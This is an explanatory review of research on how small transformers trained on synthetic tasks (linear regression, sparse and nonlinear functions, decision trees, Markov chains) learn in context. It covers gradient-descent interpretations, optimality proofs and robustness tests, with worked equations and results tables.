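# Transformers trained on synthetic function classes as a model of in-context learning in large language models

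## In-context learning and the small experiments meant to explain it

A language model is a neural network that continues text. If the text it receives, called the prompt, is "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a large language model will continue with "dog", even though the prompt doesn't mention French or ask for a translation. In-context learning is this ability to improve at a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the network's weights, the numbers set by training. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) give the French example in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. They tried to explain the ability by training a much smaller network from scratch on artificial problems. Many researchers have since done the same, because on such problems they can calculate the best possible prediction and compare the network's prediction with it.

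The term "in-context learning" took hold with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) distinguish two loops of learning. In the outer loop, training on a huge body of text adjusts the weights. The inner loop, which they call in-context learning, takes place "within the forward-pass", while the trained network reads one sequence and computes its output. They tested GPT-3 with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) and as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The usual alternative at the time was fine-tuning, which changes the weights by further training on thousands of labelled examples of the task.

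On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The examples are unlikely to have supplied the missing facts, since they were answers to other questions. Brown and colleagues leave open whether GPT-3 learned anything from the examples or only used them to identify which of its existing skills the prompt called for. They place tasks on a spectrum, from recognizing something familiar in a new format to learning a skill entirely from the prompt. They guess that GPT-3 learns to unscramble words largely from the prompt, but that its ability to translate must come from training.

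### Why language models are hard to study directly

To place a task on that spectrum, we would need to know whether the training text already contained it. Brown and colleagues looked for overlap between the training text and their tests, mostly by searching for runs of 13 words that occurred in both. For a quarter of the benchmarks, the search flagged more than half of the examples. Some of the overlap remained because of a bug in the filter, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The flags were also hard to interpret. In three reading-comprehension tests, the search flagged over 90% of the examples, but in every case the team checked by hand, the training data contained only the source passage, not the questions and answers.

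A search of this kind finds repeated strings, so it can miss training text that teaches the same task in different words. For example, a network could learn the mapping between French and English words from a phrase book, a bilingual menu or a forum post about homework, even if none of them shares a 13-word string with the test.

Researchers also lack a standard against which to measure in-context learning in large language models. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, point out that the tasks implicit in training text are too many and too complex to analyse, and that nobody has specified, except vaguely, the full range of tasks a language model ought to handle. Without a precise account of both sets of tasks, researchers cannot calculate what an ideal learner would predict after a given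 number of examples.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, fragments of words or, in the artificial problems, numbers and symbols) and represents the token at position $i$ by a vector $e_i$. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The part of a layer that moves information between positions is attention. Three matrices of trained weights turn each vector into a query $q_i = W_Q e_i$, a key $k_i = W_K e_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V e_i$, and position $j$ adds to its own vector a mixture of the values at positions up to $j$:

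$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i \le j} a_{ji}\, v_i, \qquad a_{ji} = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le j}\exp(k_l^\top q_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $P$ is another trained matrix and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The fraction on the right, called the softmax, ensures that the coefficients $a_{ji}$ are positive and sum to one, so a position whose key matches the query well gets a large share of the mixture. A layer usually runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, then passes each position separately through a small ordinary network. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to prediction.

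The softmax is awkward to handle algebraically. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, therefore study linear attention, which drops it:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_{i} (k_i^\top q_j)\, v_i$$

The output is now a plain weighted sum, and one can write down exactly what a layer with given matrices computes.

A network trained on text learns to predict the next token. At each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token (the cross-entropy). An optimizer adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss. When the target is a number, the squared difference between prediction and target replaces the cross-entropy.

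### Least squares, gradient descent and ridge regression

The artificial problem that researchers use most is linear regression. A hidden weight vector $w$ (a different thing from the network's own weights) turns each input vector $x$ into an output $y = w^\top x$, and the learner must predict the output for a new input after seeing $N$ pairs. Least squares picks the $w$ that minimizes

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$$

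Gradient descent reaches the same place in steps. It begins with some guess, often zero, and moves it in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, with a step size $\eta$ called the learning rate:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i$$

For single-number inputs and the two examples $1 \to 3$ and $2 \to 6$, least squares gives $w = 3$ directly. Gradient descent from zero with $\eta = 0.1$ gives 0.75 after one step and about 1.31 after two, and approaches 3 from below. Each example adds its own term to the sum in the update, much as each position adds a term in linear attention.

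Ridge regression adds to the sum of squared errors a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on large weights. Its solution is

$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the inputs, $y$ lists the outputs and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the small example this comes to $15/(5+\lambda)$, so a penalty of 1 pulls the estimate down from 3 to 2.5. That looks like a mistake when the data are exact, but it pays when the outputs contain random error, since a fit that follows every output also follows the error. If the task's weights come from a standard Gaussian distribution and the error from a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, then, as Raventós and colleagues set out, ridge regression with $\lambda = \sigma^2$ is the best predictor there is, in the sense of lowest expected squared error. It equals the posterior mean: the average of the answers that all possible weight vectors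 would give, each counted by its probability in the light of the examples. Without noise the penalty shrinks to nothing and ridge regression turns into least squares. (With fewer examples than dimensions many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the best choice is the shortest of them.) This is the formula against which researchers most often hold a trained network; according to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), Akyürek and colleagues showed in 2022 that transformers can learn to implement it.

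### Markov chains

Some researchers prefer to train transformers on Markov chains because, like language, they do not come in pairs of inputs and outputs. A Markov chain is a random sequence of states in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. A transition matrix holds these probabilities, with one row for each present state. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) draw a new matrix for every training sequence, with all possible rows equally likely, so the network has to infer the probabilities from the sequence itself.

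The right way to do so is to count. If the sequence so far has left state $i$ a total of $N_i$ times, and $c_{ij}$ of those times went on to state $j$, then with $k$ states the estimate is

$$P(i \to j) \approx \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

After A B A B B A, for example, the chain has left A twice and gone to B both times. The formula gives B a probability of 3/4 and A the remaining 1/4, because two observations are not enough to rule A out. The formula is slightly suboptimal in the experiment, where the first state also gives a little information about the matrix, but the difference vanishes as the sequence grows. Even a perfect predictor will often be wrong about the next state. Edelman and colleagues consider this an advantage of the problem, since the next word of a text is uncertain too.

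### The substitute experiment

Garg and colleagues replace the question of what GPT-3 learns from its prompt with one that has a definite answer. They fix a function class, i.e. a family of rules from inputs to outputs, such as all linear functions of 20 variables. One particular rule from the class is a task. A model can in-context learn the class, on their definition, if for a random task $f$, random inputs and a new input $x_{\text{query}}$ its average error stays below some small $\varepsilon$:

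$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell\big(M(P), f(x_{\text{query}})\big)\big] \le \varepsilon, \qquad P = (x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_k, f(x_k), x_{\text{query}})$$

where $\ell$ is a loss such as the squared error. The definition applies to any model, however it came by the ability.

They then train a transformer to have it. For each training prompt they draw a weight vector from a 20-dimensional standard Gaussian, draw the inputs from the same distribution, compute the outputs and write everything out as a sequence: input, output, input, output. The outputs are single numbers, so they fill them up with zeros to the length of the inputs. The network has to predict every output in the sequence from the pairs before it, and training lowers the average error over all these predictions:

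$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_P\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\big(M_\theta(P^i) - f(x_{i+1})\big)^2\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $P^i$ for the first $i$ pairs followed by the next input. The first output is pure guesswork, as there are no examples yet. After 20 pairs, without noise, the task is fully determined. Between these points lies a whole curve of errors that one can lay beside the curve for least squares.

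The network has 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, about 18,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and is trained on no text. Training runs for 500,000 steps with 64 prompts each, covering 32 million weight vectors. When tested on new weight vectors, the network has an error close to that of least squares.

Researchers work with small models outside language because they offer more control, according to a tutorial by ICLR Blogposts (2024). Variants of the experiment use this control in different ways. Raventós and colleagues draw the tasks from a finite list whose length they can set, so they can vary task diversity, the number of distinct tasks in the training data, while keeping everything else fixed. Von Oswald and colleagues put each input and its output into a single token and score only the last prediction. This lets them reduce the network to one layer of linear attention and compare its weights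 with weights they derived by hand. Edelman and colleagues use two layers of attention and chains of two or three states, few enough to see which earlier positions each head attends to. The framework is still widely used, and Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, call it particularly influential in their survey of open problems.

### What training on text does differently

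The control in these experiments also makes them less like the training of a language model. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, contrast the loss used in the experiments, which they call the in-context objective, with next-token prediction on text. Both train the network to predict the next element of a sequence, but on different data. Under the in-context objective, every training sequence consists of examples of one task in a fixed format, and the test tasks come from the same class as the training tasks. A network that ignored the examples would do no better than guessing, so training rewards in-context learning directly. Ordinary text is not structured this way, and according to Raventós and colleagues, large text collections contain very few passages in the format of a few-shot prompt. GPT-3 still acquired the ability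 to learn in context, as a by-product of next-token prediction.

Some set-ups fall between the two. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trained networks on a small artificial collection of documents, each coherent over a long stretch, but not on the prompts used in the test. These networks learned in context too. The Markov chain experiments also somewhat resemble text, because nothing separates inputs from outputs. But each training sequence comes from one chain, and predicting it well requires learning from the context, so these experiments belong with the in-context objective.

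Researchers have given three explanations of what the trained network does in its forward pass. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that the layers carry out gradient descent on a loss that the network builds from the examples in its prompt. The second explanation, which goes back to Xie and colleagues, is that the network uses Bayes' rule to infer which of its training tasks the prompt is likely to show, and predicts accordingly. The third is that attention heads find earlier occurrences of the current token and count or copy what followed them. Edelman and colleagues supply the clearest small case of this.

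Whether any of these holds for a language model is a separate question. Shen and colleagues stress that even if some set of transformer weights can run gradient descent on a given task, training on text may not produce such weights.

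## What small transformers learn from examples of functions

Garg and colleagues trained a scaled-down version of the GPT-2 architecture, the predecessor of GPT-3, on linear functions. The network has 12 layers with 8 attention heads each, and it represents each token as a vector of 256 numbers. One trained linear map converts the functions' inputs and outputs into these vectors, and another converts the final vector at each input's position into a single number, the prediction. Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, one forward pass gives a prediction after zero examples, one example, two examples and so on. Training took about seven hours on one graphics card.

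Garg and colleagues began training with easier prompts, which had 11 pairs and only 5 nonzero coordinates out of 20 in each input. Every 2,000 steps they added one coordinate and two pairs, reaching all 20 coordinates and 41 pairs after 30,000 of the 500,000 steps. This curriculum often made training four times faster, and in 50 dimensions the loss did not fall at all without it. In 20 dimensions the network ended up about equally accurate with or without the curriculum, so in-context learning did not depend on it. Without the curriculum, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops sharply, at a point that varies from run to run.

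### Linear functions

Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by 20, the average squared size of an output, so always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The expected error of least squares falls linearly, to $1 - k/20$ after $k$ examples and zero from the twentieth on, because each example determines the hidden weight vector along one more direction. The network's error stays close to that of least squares, at 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40.

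They also compared it with two cruder methods that attention could plausibly carry out more easily. Nearest neighbours averages the outputs of the few examples whose inputs lie closest to the new one. The other method, averaging, estimates the weight vector as

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_i\,x_i$$

which is also what a single step of gradient descent from zero gives if the learning rate is 1. For Gaussian inputs this estimate is correct on average, but it ignores the chance overlaps between the inputs, for which least squares corrects. Its expected error works out at $21/k$, still above 0.5 after 40 examples. The network does far better than both methods, so it must do more than look up similar inputs or add up the examples once.

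With the examples fixed, the network's output depends only on the new input $x$. If the network computes the right linear function, $w^\top x$, its gradient with respect to $x$ is $w$. Garg and colleagues computed the network's gradient for 1,280 prompts and found that it pointed almost exactly along $w$ once there were 20 examples. With fewer, it pointed along the part of $w$ that the examples determine, as it would for least squares. Doubling the new input or shrinking it to a sixteenth of its usual size raised the error little, and beyond that range the predictions slowly got worse.

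### Could the network have memorized its training tasks?

The inputs in a prompt of 40 examples amount to 800 random numbers, so the network has almost certainly never met a similar prompt in training. But it might have stored the weight vectors of its training tasks, 32 million of them, and picked whichever fitted the examples. Garg and colleagues worked out how well this could go at best. For a new weight vector $w_*$ and the set $S$ of training vectors, the expected error of the closest one is

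$$\mathbb{E}_{w_*}\left[\min_{w \in S}\frac{\|w-w_*\|^2}{20}\right]$$

They estimated this by sampling and got 0.216, which is generous because it assumes the network always finds the closest vector. Even 32 million random points are sparse in 20 dimensions. The trained network's error after 40 examples is more than 200 times smaller.

A second experiment used a network trained on only 10,000 weight vectors, with fresh inputs in every prompt. Predicting with the closest of these vectors would now give an error of 0.505, but the network did almost as well as the one trained on 32 million. Even 1,000 vectors were enough for some in-context learning. A network trained on a limited number of complete prompts, so that the inputs repeated too, needed about a million prompts to do as well.

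This rules out the possibility that the network retrieves a single stored vector. It could still blend many stored vectors, but finding the blend that fits the examples is close to solving the regression problem itself. The experiment also doesn't show how networks shift to memorizing tasks as the number of training tasks falls, which Raventós and colleagues later studied.

### Sparse functions and the prior

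Garg and colleagues next trained a network on functions for which least squares is no longer best: linear functions in which only 3 of the 20 weights, chosen at random, differ from zero. The standard method for such problems is Lasso, which minimizes

$$\frac{1}{2k}\|y - Xw\|^2 + \alpha\sum_{j=1}^{20}|w_j|$$

The penalty on absolute values, unlike the squared penalty of ridge regression, sets many weights exactly to zero. No formula gives the solution directly, so software finds it by iteration.

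After 5 examples, the network's error was 0.58 and Lasso's was 0.62. After 10, the network's was 0.09 and Lasso's was 0.08. The expected error of least squares is 0.75 after 5 examples and 0.5 after 10. The network's small lead after 5 examples means little, because Garg and colleagues used a single value of $\alpha$ for Lasso, the one of five that performed best at 10 examples.

With 10 examples and 20 unknown weights, many weight vectors fit the examples, and any method has to choose among them by a criterion that does not come from the prompt. Least squares picks the shortest vector, whereas Lasso favours one with few non-zero weights. The network's preference for sparse vectors cannot come from the architecture either, since the same architecture matches least squares when it is trained on dense functions, whose weights are all non-zero. That leaves the training data, in which every task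 had three non-zero weights. The distribution of training tasks has become the network's prior, an assumption about which tasks are likely that is in place before the first example.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), at Google DeepMind, tested this more directly in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, using a network of the same size. They trained one network on dense functions only and another on functions with two non-zero weights, then tested each on the other's class. Both did badly, although all the functions were linear. A network trained on an equal mixture did about as well on each class as the network trained only on that class, so a few examples were enough for it to use the right assumption. On functions with around four non-zero weights, its predictions fell between those of the two single-class networks. *In-Context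 Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) extends the comparison to other linear problems, such as weight vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1, and again reports errors that agree with those of the Bayesian predictor or, where that is too hard to compute, with strong baselines.

The network matches Lasso, a practical algorithm, but falls some way short of using the sparsity prior fully. There are only 1,140 ways to choose 3 coordinates out of 20, and without noise, four examples almost always rule out every wrong choice. A predictor that tried all 1,140 choices would therefore make no error after four examples, while the network still had an error of 0.58 after five. Its performance doesn't show whether it works the way Lasso does. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves that a transformer with a moderate number of layers can carry out Lasso approximately, but not that training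 produces such a transformer.

### Neural networks and decision trees

Garg and colleagues then moved on to functions that are not linear. In one experiment, each task is itself a small neural network with two layers and 100 hidden units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{100}\alpha_i\,\max(0,\,w_i^\top x)$$

with random $\alpha_i$ and $w_i$. Such a function has 2,100 adjustable numbers, and the prompt offers at most 100 examples. As a baseline, they took a fresh network of this form for each prompt and trained it on the examples with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, for 5,000 steps. After 100 examples the baseline and the transformer both had an error of 0.17. The transformer gets there in one forward pass, though only after long training on functions of the same kind.

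They also tested the same transformer on linear functions, which it had not seen in training. Its error was 0.34 after 20 examples, 0.05 after 50 and 0.01 after 100. Networks trained on the examples by gradient descent had errors of 0.37, 0.04 and 0.003, while least squares makes no error once it has 20 examples. The transformer thus behaved as if the examples came from a two-layer network, and approached the linear function only as it received more of them. Its ability to do this is less surprising given that each of its training functions contains a linear function, since $\max(0,z) = z/2 + |z|/2$. This linear part accounts on average for half of the squared output.

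The results were most striking for decision trees. In each tree, an input goes through four tests in a row, each checking whether a particular coordinate is positive, and ends at one of 16 leaves with a random value. Greedy learning, the usual way to learn a tree from data, picks the test that best separates high outputs from low ones, splits the examples accordingly and repeats. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. The errors after 100 examples were as follows.

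| Method | Given the raw inputs | Given only the signs of the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.12 | not tested |
| Greedy tree learning | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Boosting (XGBoost) | 0.62 | 0.31 |

The second column matters because the true trees depend only on the signs of the inputs. With raw inputs, the standard methods must also learn where to place each threshold, while the transformer was trained on millions of trees with every threshold at zero. Giving the standard methods the signs halves the error of boosting, but that error is still more than twice the transformer's. The transformer's remaining advantage comes from training data that also fixed the depth of the trees and the distribution of the leaf values. The result therefore shows that the transformer is better on this distribution of trees, not at learning trees in general. It learned its method without a known algorithm to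 imitate, since nobody has a good account of which efficient algorithms learn trees well. Garg and colleagues suggest that one might extract a new algorithm from the trained network.

*MotherTree* (2026), a transformer trained on synthetic data sets, builds on this idea by outputting a complete decision tree in one forward pass. Users can inspect and share the tree, whereas the network in the original experiment returns only predictions.

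The results do not seem to depend on left-to-right prediction. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, repeated the experiments on linear functions, trees and two-layer networks. They trained a GPT-2-style model and another that processes the whole prompt at once and fills in masked outputs. The two models had comparable errors on every function class.

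### Prompts unlike the training prompts

In most of these tests, the prompts came from the same distribution as the training prompts. Least squares would work just as well on other prompts, because it doesn't use any information about the input distribution. Garg and colleagues tested whether this is also true of the network trained on linear functions by changing the test prompts in eight ways. They kept the average size of the inputs the same as in training, except when they were testing changes in scale.

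| Change to the prompt | Error of the network | Error of least squares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 after 20 examples, 0.0006 after 40 | 0 from 20 examples on |
| Inputs lie in a random 10-dimensional subspace | 0.036 after 10, 0.0014 after 20, 0.00057 after 40 | 0 from 10 examples on |
| Inputs vary far more in some directions than in others | Like least squares up to 10 examples, then levels off | 0 from 20 examples on |
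| Outputs contain noise of variance 1 | Close to least squares, except near 20 examples | Peaks near 20 examples |
| Coordinates keep the same signs in all examples, but not in the new input | 0.062 after 20, 0.004 after 40 | 0 from 20 examples on |
| New input is orthogonal to all examples | Close to 1 | 1 |
| New input repeats one of the examples | 0.001 after 10 and 20, 0.0005 after 40 | 0 |
| Weights are 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3 times as large | 0.0012, 0.0008, 0.0016, 0.0278 after 40 | 0 after 40 |
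| Inputs are 1/3, 1/2, 2 or 3 times as large | 0.30, 0.013, 0.043, 0.58 after 40 | 0 after 40 |

Several of these tests rule out simpler explanations. When the signs of the coordinates are the same in all examples, the new input usually lies far from every example, and nearest neighbours does poorly. The network does well, but its error is three times the usual figure after 20 examples and almost seven times after 40, so Garg and colleagues' claim that the mismatch does not affect it is too strong. In the subspace test, every input after the tenth is a linear combination of earlier ones and adds no new information. The network handles this redundancy well, even though it appears in the training prompts only after the twentieth example. When the new input is orthogonal to the examples, they contain no information about its output, and the network correctly predicts a value near zero.

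In the noise test, the error of least squares rises to a peak near 20 examples and then falls, a pattern statisticians call double descent. With exactly 20 noisy examples, least squares fits every output perfectly, noise included, so its weight vector can be very wrong. With more examples, the noise begins to cancel out. Ridge regression with the right penalty would avoid the peak, but the network shows it just as least squares does, as one would expect if the network's prior came from training prompts without noise.

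The error grew most when the inputs changed. In the test with uneven inputs, the variance in the $i$-th direction was proportional to $1/i^2$, so the weakest direction had 1/400 of the variance of the strongest. The network stopped improving after about 10 examples, though in most cases its error was still less than half that of nearest neighbours. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) found a similar weakness by mathematically analysing a much simpler network, a single trained layer of linear attention. That network tolerates a new input from a different distribution, but not a change in the distribution of the example inputs. Varying that distribution from prompt to prompt during training did not fix this.

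The network's error rose from 0.0006 to 0.58 when the inputs were three times as large, a change to which least squares adapts automatically. Garg and colleagues conclude from the tests as a whole that the network has learned linear regression "to some generality", which is fair if one stresses "some". Later tests found stricter limits. In *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) trained a network on inputs from a 10-dimensional subspace, and it failed on inputs from outside that subspace. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar collapse where classical regression stays exact.

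### Model size and dimension

To measure the effect of network size, Garg and colleagues added two smaller networks, one with 3 layers and 0.2 million weights and one with 6 layers and 1.2 million, and trained all three sizes on linear functions of 10 to 50 variables. They gave each network twice as many examples as there were variables, and trained it three times from different random starting weights. The error rose with the number of variables and fell with network size.

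Size helped most on the changed prompts. With uneven inputs and with mismatched signs, the hardest tests in high dimensions, a larger network often had a much lower error even when its gain on ordinary prompts was tiny. For noisy outputs, though, 1.2 million weights were already about enough to match the error of least squares, and even the smallest network gave the right answer to orthogonal inputs. Larger networks did not do consistently better on rescaled inputs, where the results varied widely between training runs even with 10 variables.

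Adding layers also does not remove the small error that remains on ordinary prompts. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, trained transformers of up to 64 layers on problems with 5 unknown weights and 20 noiseless examples. The first layers reduced the error quickly, faster than the same number of gradient descent steps, but 64 layers did hardly better than 32. The mean squared error levelled off at about $10^{-8}$, roughly a million times the error gradient descent reaches if it runs long enough.

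## The view that the network runs gradient descent on its examples

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize that trained transformers perform one step of gradient descent in each layer. Each step would slightly improve an estimate of $w$, the hidden weight vector of the task in the prompt, while the transformer's own weights stay fixed. The researchers call such a network a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety for a trained system that runs an optimization of its own.

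### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose the current estimate is $w_0$ and one gradient step on the squared error changes it by $\Delta w$. The prediction for a new input $x_{\text{query}}$ then changes by

$$\Delta w^\top x_{\text{query}} = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_0^\top x_i - y_i)\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}})$$

A gradient descent step changes the prediction for a new input by a sum, to which each example contributes its current error multiplied by the dot product of its input with the new input. In linear attention, each position contributes its value vector multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. The two sums are equal if the values hold the errors, the keys hold the example inputs, and the query holds the new input.

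To arrange this, von Oswald and colleagues put each example into one token, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, and choose the matrices

$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ w_0^\top & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I$$

The keys and queries are now $(x_i, 0)$, and the values are $(0,\; w_0^\top x_i - y_i)$. If only the examples supply keys and values, the layer leaves the input $x_j$ in each token as it is and changes only the last entry:

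$$y_j \;\leftarrow\; y_j + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w_0^\top x_i - y_i)\,(x_i^\top x_j) \;=\; y_j - \Delta w^\top x_j$$

The new input enters as the token $(x_{\text{query}},\, -w_0^\top x_{\text{query}})$. Its last entry becomes $-(w_0 + \Delta w)^\top x_{\text{query}}$, the negative of the updated model's prediction. Multiplying by $-1$ then gives the prediction itself.

The layer subtracts from each example's output the part that the change in weights, $\Delta w$, accounts for, without storing $\Delta w$ itself. This leaves a regression problem of the same form with new targets, so a second layer with the same matrices carries out a second gradient step.

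Take the examples $1 \to 2$ and $2 \to 4$, the new input 3 and the starting weight 0. With a step size of 0.4, gradient descent arrives at the weight $\frac{0.4}{2}(2\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 2) = 2$ and predicts $2\cdot 3 = 6$. The attention layer multiplies each output by the product of the two inputs, which gives $2\cdot(1\cdot 3) = 6$ and $4\cdot(2\cdot 3) = 24$, and scales the sum of 30 by 0.2. The result is 6 again. With a step size of 0.2, the answer takes several layers to emerge:

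| | First example | Second example | New input | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | (1, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 0) | 0 |
| After one layer | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −3) | 3 |
| After two layers | (1, 0.5) | (2, 1) | (3, −4.5) | 4.5 |
| After three layers | (1, 0.25) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −5.25) | 5.25 |

Gradient descent outside the network passes through the weights 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and makes the same predictions.

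The step size of 0.4 gives the exact answer in one step only because it suits these two inputs. If the examples were $2 \to 4$ and $4 \to 8$, which follow the same rule, the same layer would produce a weight of 8 and predict 24. The step size is part of the matrix $P$, so the layer cannot adapt it to the prompt. Training can at best find a value that works well on average.

### The weights that training finds

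The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training might produce others. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore trained a single layer of linear attention on regression problems with 10-dimensional inputs, 10 examples and no noise. They drew the inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and the task weights from a standard Gaussian, with new tasks at every training step. As a control, they used the constructed weights with the step size that gave the lowest loss on 10,000 tasks.

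The trained layer reached the same loss as the control. The researchers then compared the two on another 10,000 tasks. Like Garg and colleagues, they recovered each predictor's weight vector from the gradient of its prediction. They measured the vectors' agreement by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when both point in the same direction. By the end of training, the vectors were almost perfectly aligned and the predictions were nearly identical.

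Two different algorithms can make the same predictions, so the researchers also looked at the weights. In linear attention, only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$ affect the output, and doubling the first while halving the second leaves the output unchanged. After correcting for this, the researchers found that the trained matrices visibly matched the constructed ones. They also averaged the two sets of matrices, and the resulting network had the same loss as either original. One would expect the average to perform worse if the trained layer had been doing something else.

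The match also held on prompts unlike those in training. When the researchers enlarged the inputs or the task weights, the trained layer's loss rose just as the control's did, since both had a step size suited to the original range. They also applied the trained layer repeatedly, though it had learned to predict in one pass. Both the layer and the control soon diverged, but with every update scaled by 0.75, both lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps.

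In a further experiment, the layer was trained repeatedly on the same limited set of tasks. It did not align with gradient descent when the set had 128 tasks, but it aligned almost perfectly when the set had more than 2,048.

This evidence is stronger than a comparison of errors because it extends to the individual matrices. However, a single layer of linear attention is limited in what it can compute, so there may have been few other solutions for training to find.

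### Why one gradient step is the best a single layer can do

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, confirm this suspicion. They consider inputs and task weights from standard Gaussian distributions, with Gaussian noise in the outputs, and ask which of all possible settings of a one-layer, one-head linear-attention network has the lowest expected loss. Every such setting, they prove, makes the prediction

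$$\hat y = \eta\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\, x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$$

for one particular $\eta$, which here includes the factor $1/N$. This is one gradient step from zero.

Their proof starts from ridge regression, the best predictor for this problem. They show that the network's expected loss equals a constant plus the expected squared distance between the weight vector it implicitly uses and the ridge solution $\hat w$. The network cannot compute $\hat w$, because that requires inverting a matrix built from the examples, and one layer of linear attention can only multiply and add. Minimizing the loss therefore means finding the closest vector to $\hat w$ that the network can compute.

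Symmetry narrows down which estimate is best. A task $w$ is as likely as $-w$, and the same holds for the noise, so flipping the sign of every output in a prompt gives an equally likely prompt. This also flips the sign of $\hat w$, so any part of the network's estimate that doesn't change sign cannot reduce the average error. The remaining estimates have the form $A\sum_i y_i x_i$, where $A$ is a matrix. Because the Gaussian distributions are the same in every direction, the best $A$ only multiplies the vector by a number.

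For problems without noise, the best step size has a simple formula. With the factor $1/N$ written separately, as in the first construction, it is

$$\eta = \frac{N}{N+d+1}$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The expected error of the resulting prediction works out at $(d+1)/(N+d+1)$ of the average squared output. In 20 dimensions with 40 examples, this is $21/61$, or 0.34. The 12-layer network of Garg and colleagues had an error of 0.0006 on the same problem. If that network uses gradient descent, it must take many steps or improve on the plain method.

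Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, solved the one-layer problem for inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. Plain gradient descent handles such inputs badly, because one step size has to serve all directions. Preconditioned gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix $A$,

$$w \leftarrow w - A\,\nabla L(w)$$

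so that it can take longer steps in some directions. Ahn and colleagues assume noiseless outputs, task weights from a standard Gaussian and Gaussian inputs whose variances along the main axes are $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_d$. The loss is then lowest when $A$ has the same axes and multiplies the gradient along axis $i$ by

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\lambda_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

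For two directions with variances 4 and 1, the factors are 0.20 and 0.63 with 10 examples, and 0.249 and 0.994 with 1,000. As the number of examples grows, they approach the inverse variances, 1/4 and 1, which would give every direction the same rate of progress. The sum in the denominator makes the steps smaller when there are few examples, much like the penalty in ridge regression. Mahankali and colleagues prove a similar result for task weights that vary most in the directions where the inputs vary least. In their case, $A$ is exactly proportional to the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix.

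These factors come from the distribution of training inputs, and the layer applies the same factors to every prompt. This is why such a layer fails when the distribution of the example inputs changes, as the previous section reported. If all the inputs in a prompt double, the correct output also doubles, but the layer's prediction grows eightfold because it multiplies three quantities that have each doubled.

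Neither proof shows that training finds the best weights. The training loss is not convex, so an optimizer could settle on a worse solution. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* proves that an idealized form of training, with infinitely small steps and an unlimited supply of noiseless prompts, always reaches the best solution from certain starting weights. That solution is the preconditioned step that Ahn and colleagues describe. The starting weights must be small enough, the value matrix must initially pass on only the outputs, and the attention scores must initially depend only on the inputs. The proof does not cover other starting points.

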